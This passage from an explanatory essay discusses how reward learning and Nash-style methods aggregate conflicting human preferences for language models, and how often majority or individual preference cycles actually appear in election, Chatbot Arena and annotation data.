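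In another of their experiments, two out of five people ranked red first, green second and blue third, and the other three ranked blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the Condorcet winner, because three of the five prefer it to each other colour. The maximal lottery method chose blue. RLHF chose red, which wins seven pairwise comparisons in total (five against green and two against blue), while blue wins six. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue. It therefore violated Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two.

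Maura-Rivero and his co-authors call the choice of red counterintuitive. But a majority alone may not be the best way to choose, because two in five people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last.

Red is a reasonable compromise, and the majority's favourite leaves the minority worse off in a way that a count of head-to-head wins doesn't measure.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, showed when such methods are needed. Ignoring ties, scores can agree with the majority on every pair of answers if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They also proved that if at least three people rank the answers at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. This holds even if some answers are moderately more likely than others to rank high.

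A cycle somewhere among many answers is less serious for reward models than it sounds. A hundred answers form 161,700 groups of three, so at least one group will probably contain a cycle even if cycles are very rare. A cycle among three poor answers does no harm if the language model never gives those answers.

Liu and colleagues also show that Nash learning varies its answers only when there is no Condorcet winner. In one example, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% support. The Nash policy always gives the fourth answer, although nearly half of the people prefer each of the others to it. In another example, four answers form a cycle, but the policy gives three of them a third of the time each and never gives the other.

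Their proofs assume that each person has a consistent ranking. They write that circular individual preferences "would make it impossible to align with a single individual, let alone a group". This is too pessimistic. The Nash policy depends only on the pooled percentages, so it would be the same for the circular town as for the consistent one.

A lottery can even suit Ana on her own. Brandl and Brandt, in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), cite a 1971 result by Hugo Sonnenschein about preferences that are continuous and convex, which roughly means that they still hold when the options change slightly or are mixed together. If the available options include all the mixtures, someone with such preferences always has an option she likes at least as much as any other, even if her preferences aren't transitive. For example, if Ana compares lotteries by which is more likely to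 give her the ticket she prefers, she likes an equal chance of each ticket at least as much as any other lottery.

### What an equal lottery leaves out

An equal lottery avoids favouring one answer for no reason, but it doesn't preserve the direction of the circle or the size of the majorities. If people instead preferred B to A, C to B and A to C, the solution would still be one third each. It would also be the same whether each majority was 51% or 99%. The preference model contains this information, but someone who saw only the language model's answers could not recover it.

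The lottery doesn't satisfy Ana for long either. If she draws the coast ticket, she would rather have the city. But each of the three friends has a one-in-three chance of getting their first choice and being content with it.

The friends could do better still by travelling separately. A chatbot can often do the same, because it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. With data showing that Ben likes short replies and Chloe likes detailed ones, it could satisfy both, and the majority cycle would no longer matter. This wouldn't help Ana, whose own preferences form a circle.

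### How common cycles are in pooled data

If every way of dividing a large group of voters among the six possible rankings of three options is equally likely, the chance of a majority cycle is one in 16, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012). Real groups don't form this way, so the figure is only a point of comparison.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that 86% of the elections it studied had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that never lost head to head. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other, which guarantees a cycle. However, the elections include bicycle races and rankings of cities, so not all of them record people's preferences.

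Cycles are also uncommon in people's judgements of arguments. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), comparisons were transitive in 96.2% of 892 groups of three arguments, against the 75% expected if each comparison were decided by a coin toss.

Other studies can seem to conflict because they count different things. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) found no majority cycles in a selected part of a large collection of sushi rankings. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) found cycles in most of its seven datasets, which covered food, jokes, films, an election and online games. In five of them, more than half of the items belonged to at least one cycle. But most items can belong to a cycle even when cycles are rare. Ten items form 120 groups of three, and just two three-item cycles with no items in common would include six of the ten.

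The largest test for language models uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that majority preferences among three models in its data are not transitive, although one model still beats all the others. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes and asked whether one score per model was enough to predict them.

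The scores did not fully account for people's votes, but cycles were not the main problem. People chose more decisively between closely related language models than the scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A small correction for models in the same family improved the predictions. More flexible statistical models, including one that can represent cycles, reduced the average prediction error by at most about 0.02% and did worse on pairs of language models they had not seen.

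This is good evidence that cycles contribute little to the overall rankings on Chatbot Arena. It is weaker evidence about cycles among particular answers, because the site's scores average over many prompts. People might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A on a question about poetry, and the reverse on a question about tax, and the two cycles would cancel out.

Some engineers remove cycles before they affect the scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process for finding inconsistent groups of labels, including cycles and near ties, so that they don't dominate training. The paper attributes these inconsistencies to answers of similar quality, questions with several good answers, and disagreement between groups of annotators. This process resembles preference purification and has the same risk. A near tie may be noise, but a model of two groups' values should include their disagreements.

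### Whether one person's comparisons form a circle

None of these rates measures how often an individual's preferences are circular. When people rank all the options, as in the sushi data, no individual can report a cycle, so any cycle must come from combining the rankings. On Chatbot Arena, people judge each prompt once, so we can't check whether one person's choices among three answers to the same prompt would be circular.

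Large datasets of human judgements don't necessarily show whether those judgements are transitive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembled 1.3 million human judgements of long answers, but tested the transitivity of language models acting as judges. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested its model on cycles that the researchers built from ratings, not on cycles found in people's choices. They switched criteria between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty.

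*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes testing for cycles directly by having one annotator compare all three pairs in a set of three items. It also warns that someone who judges one pair of sentences by grammar and the next by style may produce a cycle without having circular preferences about either.

Ordinary inconsistency would also produce cycles. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

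To see what this implies, suppose each person has a fixed, transitive ranking and follows it 80% of the time. They will give the same answer twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², which is 68%. If they compare three answers, their choices will form a circle with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

So a cycle rate of 16% could come entirely from people with consistent preferences. The true figure would probably be lower, since people make fewer mistakes between their best and worst options, but even a substantial rate would not show that anyone's preferences were circular. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the comparisons, as Butler and Pogrebna did with lotteries, let people say when they have no preference, and check whether the same cycles recur.
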